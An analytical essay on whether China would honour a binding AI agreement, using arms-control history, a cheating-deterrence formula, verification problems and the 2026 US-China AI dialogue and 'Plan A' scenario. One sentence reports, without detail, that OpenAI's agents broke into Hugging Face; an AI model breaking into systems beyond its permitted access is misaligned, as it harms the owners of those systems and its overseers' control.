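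Mattes and Rodríguez (2014), in *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, pointed out that some autocracies share the features that are supposed to make democracies good partners. Insiders can hold the leader to account, he cannot change policy on a whim, and outsiders can see some of what the government does. Using records of how countries dealt with one another between 1990 and 2004, they found that single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist or military ones. Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, reached a similar conclusion about treaties. Earlier studies may have found an advantage for democracies partly because they did not distinguish well enough among kinds of dictatorship.

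On this evidence, China should be one of the more cooperative autocracies, unless Xi has removed so many checks on himself that the country now behaves like a personalist regime.

But a government can cooperate readily and still cheat. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely to break their alliances when war came, and that governments of all kinds were more likely to break them if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) studied a longer period and found that governments kept their alliance commitments in 66 percent of cases before the Second World War and in only 22 percent after it.

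Those rates are probably too low for an AI agreement, because a promise to join someone else's war is unusually hard to keep. Rates from ordinary treaties are probably too high. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments comply with most treaties because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. The right reference class is agreements in which rivals gave up something they wanted and had a reason to cheat. There are few of these, so we have to look at them one by one.

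### One government, two treaties

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons but provides for no inspections. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, as part of a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and foreigners learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. One of its former managers, Ken Alibek, said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans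 were also cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev accepted the kind of inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, and American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. During the negotiations the Americans themselves dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in secret American sites.

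The Soviet germ weapons programme was still running when Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The same government kept one treaty while breaking another, so its general trustworthiness can't explain the difference. The difference in inspection is a better explanation, though not the only one. Laboratories are easier to hide than missiles, Moscow may have valued germ weapons more, and historians disagree about how much Gorbachev knew of the programme.

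Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile around 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014, and Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. By 2017 Russia was deploying the missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. American intelligence had found the violation without inspectors, but for years Russia faced few consequences for it.

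### China's promise on cyber theft

In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The pledge still allowed ordinary spying on governments.

The best-known measurement is *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It counted 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected were based in China. Break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and soon after American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and bringing freelance hackers under control. The pledge may have helped, but much of the change was already under way.

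FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so part of the drop may have come from hackers hiding better. By late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had broken the pledge. A forecaster who expected China to keep the pledge would have seemed right for a year or two.

At the same press conference in 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands. By 2018 it had reportedly put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles there. Commercial satellites had photographed the building work for years, but no government was willing to penalise China much for it.

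China's record on limiting its own weapons is thin. According to a Quincy Institute brief, the main arms limits were between Washington and Moscow, while China usually stayed out and kept a smaller force. China has accepted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, evidence that it can tolerate foreign inspectors. But it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024, after American arms sales to Taiwan.

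China's record on trade deals is mixed. It bought less than 60 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting trade. Under the truce of October 2025, it was meeting its target for soybeans but falling behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, according to Bessent in ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). American officials also complained about deliveries of rare earths. Both complaints come from the American side. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said that Beijing wanted lower American tariffs before it promised to buy more.

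### Democracies leave too

Chinese officials who wonder whether Washington would keep an AI agreement also have a record to study.

| Agreement | In force | Means of checking | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | since 1975 | None | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Satellites | The Soviet Union built a banned radar and later agreed to dismantle it; the United States withdrew |
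| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Inspectors until 2001 | Russia cheated; the United States withdrew |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2011–2026 | Inspectors until 2020 | Russia suspended its part in 2023; the treaty expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 for the United States | Inspectors | The United States withdrew while inspectors were reporting that Iran complied |

In these cases Moscow cheated in secret, while Washington withdrew openly. A government that gives notice lets its partner prepare, but anyone forecasting whether a limit will still hold in ten years has to count both secret violations and open withdrawals. Democracies do not always act openly. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful explosion.

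An agreement that ends badly may still have been worth having. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the ABM Treaty guided American policy on missile defence for more than two decades before the United States left. The expiry of New START in February 2026 left the United States and Russia without agreed limits on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in over 50 years, according to *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026).

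### When cheating does not pay

A government with no scruples will still keep an agreement if it expects to lose by breaking it. Suppose that cheating gains it *G* if nobody finds out and costs it *L* if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is *p*. On average it can expect:

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

This is below zero when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose a secret AI project is worth 30 to a government if it stays hidden, but the government loses 70 if other governments discover it, because they impose sanctions and resume racing. Cheating then brings an average gain only if the chance of detection is below 30 ÷ (30 + 70), or 30 percent. The average gain is 10 if the chance is 20 percent, and the average loss is 10 if it is 40 percent.

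Suppose outsiders cannot tell whether the government is honest or would cheat whenever it would gain from it, and think the two equally likely. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, there is a 40 percent chance that the government cheats undetected. If the chance of detection is 40 percent, neither kind of government cheats, so outsiders no longer need to know which kind they are dealing with. Inspection also makes each side more confident that its rival is holding back, and in an assurance game each side needs that confidence.

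The threshold can move a long way:

- **A bigger prize.** If a secret project could bring a decisive lead worth 630, the chance of detection would have to exceed 90 percent.
- **A weak response.** If the government expects others to punish it only half the time, as Russia might have in the INF case, its expected loss falls to 35 and the threshold rises to 46 percent.
- **A slow project.** If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, their chance over four years is 34 percent. They could therefore deter a project that takes four years, but not one that takes one.

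The government's decision depends on its own estimate of these numbers. Khrushchev wrongly thought he could get his missiles into Cuba before the Americans found them. Good inspections will not deter a leader who underestimates them, or one whose advisers are afraid to tell him that cheating would be discovered.

### What inspectors would have to find

Arms control worked best for things that inspectors could count, such as missiles and bombers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that AI does not fit this method, because it is a general capability with uses across the economy. That is a good objection to counting AI systems. It is weaker against counting chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. To catch a government that was building forbidden AI, others would have to detect at least one of these:

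- a data centre that it had not declared;
- a declared data centre doing forbidden training while claiming to do something else;
- a stolen or secretly copied model;
- research into methods that need less computing power.

The undeclared data centre is the easiest to find if it is large. To check what a declared one is doing, inspectors would need to monitor its chips. The last two items might leave inspectors almost nothing to see.

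*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes two general difficulties. An inspector who can see enough to confirm that a data centre is following the rules may also see trade secrets or military work, which American officials also worried about in 1987. And a government can show inspectors every chip it has declared, but it can't easily prove that it has no others. The report still argues that verification may be workable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of a draft treaty, also acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, but accepts that risk on the grounds that a race is more dangerous.

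### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 need little verification because they require so little of either government. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Nobody outside the two governments can therefore tell whether Washington would have had to report it when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

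A communication channel also helps only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Chinese text said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American text as saying "by November". By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. Their armed forces did meet twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a planned memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

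The US and China gave different accounts of what Trump and Xi said about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi said that the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, 2026). That account does not mention the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. Bessent is the source for that promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

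That week, according to CNA, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

These statements do not directly contradict one another. "Human control" is broad enough to include military decisions, and a president can want safety rules at home without wanting a world regulator. But it will be hard to accuse China of breaking a promise that does not appear in its own published account.

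One precedent for what may happen next is the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nearly two years later, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticized the nuclear powers for still not having held sustained talks on how to put that principle into practice.

Uppsala University (2026) describes a scale for sorting such agreements by oversight. Near the top, outsiders check compliance. Below that, governments report on themselves, and further down they only consult each other. Nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements are at the bottom, with no oversight. The AI dialogue and the incident channel amount to consultation, and the promise about military decisions has no oversight. A binding limit would have to specify what neither country may build and who checks compliance.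 The two governments have published nothing of that kind.

The talks may still be worth holding, since officials who know each other can settle technical questions before a crisis. But they may be fragile. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made AI safety talks less likely, and that Chinese officials no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington.

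### What "Plan A" expects from Beijing

The most detailed picture of a binding agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains how the plan would work. After several alarming advances in AI, the American president proposes joint regulation. China's leaders agree because they share some of the fears and because they are losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie. The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.

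The plan does not rely on Beijing's honesty. Inspectors could trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, and the plan assumes that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. By the plan's calculations, such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

*AI 2040* predicts that a secret training run would be slow. If a run would take three months on all of a country's chips, it would take almost 17 years on 1.5 percent of them. But the result depends heavily on the share of chips hidden. If China hid 5 percent, the run would take five years. If its researchers also found a method that needed a tenth of the computing power, it would take six months. Smuggling has already made China's chips hard to count, which is a reason to be cautious about the estimate that only 1.5 percent would be hidden. In an online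 discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter feared that researchers would discover such a method. Another pointed out that two governments that both knew of one could each use it in secret. The plan would slow research into better algorithms to reduce this danger.

Critics also doubt China's motives for signing. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China gains most by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog made a similar point in response to the plan's claim that a secret project would have less than a 10 percent chance of success. He argued that China would win even if the project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the Americans.

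If China's leaders wanted above all to slow the United States, they would have good reason to sign, but also a reason not to cheat. Once inspectors found the secret project, the Americans would go back to full speed. In the earlier formula, *L* would be larger, so a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter China. The objection is much stronger if Washington would hesitate to end the agreement after finding a violation, as it did with the INF Treaty.

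The record supports the plan's expectation that Beijing will hide what it can, since the Soviet Union did so under a treaty with no inspections. Gorbachev's reversal in 1987 shows that a Communist government can accept intrusive inspection after decades of refusing it, although he was trying to escape an arms race that his economy could not sustain. China has given no sign that it is close to a similar reversal. It has never let a rival's inspectors into its most important technology sites, and its officials have rejected calls for a slowdown.

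*AI 2040* gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The earlier table allows a rough check. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, the INF Treaty 31, New START 12 until Russia suspended it, and the Iran deal about two. That is four failures in 75 years, or about 5 percent a year, which implies about a 42 percent chance of failure over ten years. The true rate for arms control is probably lower, because this sample contains only agreements that failed. But an AI agreement would require much more than most of these did, and the technology would change faster.

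Friedman reports that the individual authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent. At the midpoint of 9 percent, the chance that it happens and survives its first ten years intact is about 5 percent.

The figure is low only partly because of Beijing. Alexander explains that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices, while other governments behave as they naturally would. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". He also ruled out the openness that inspections would require. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. A president who held that view would not propose Plan A, so Beijing would have no agreement to keep.
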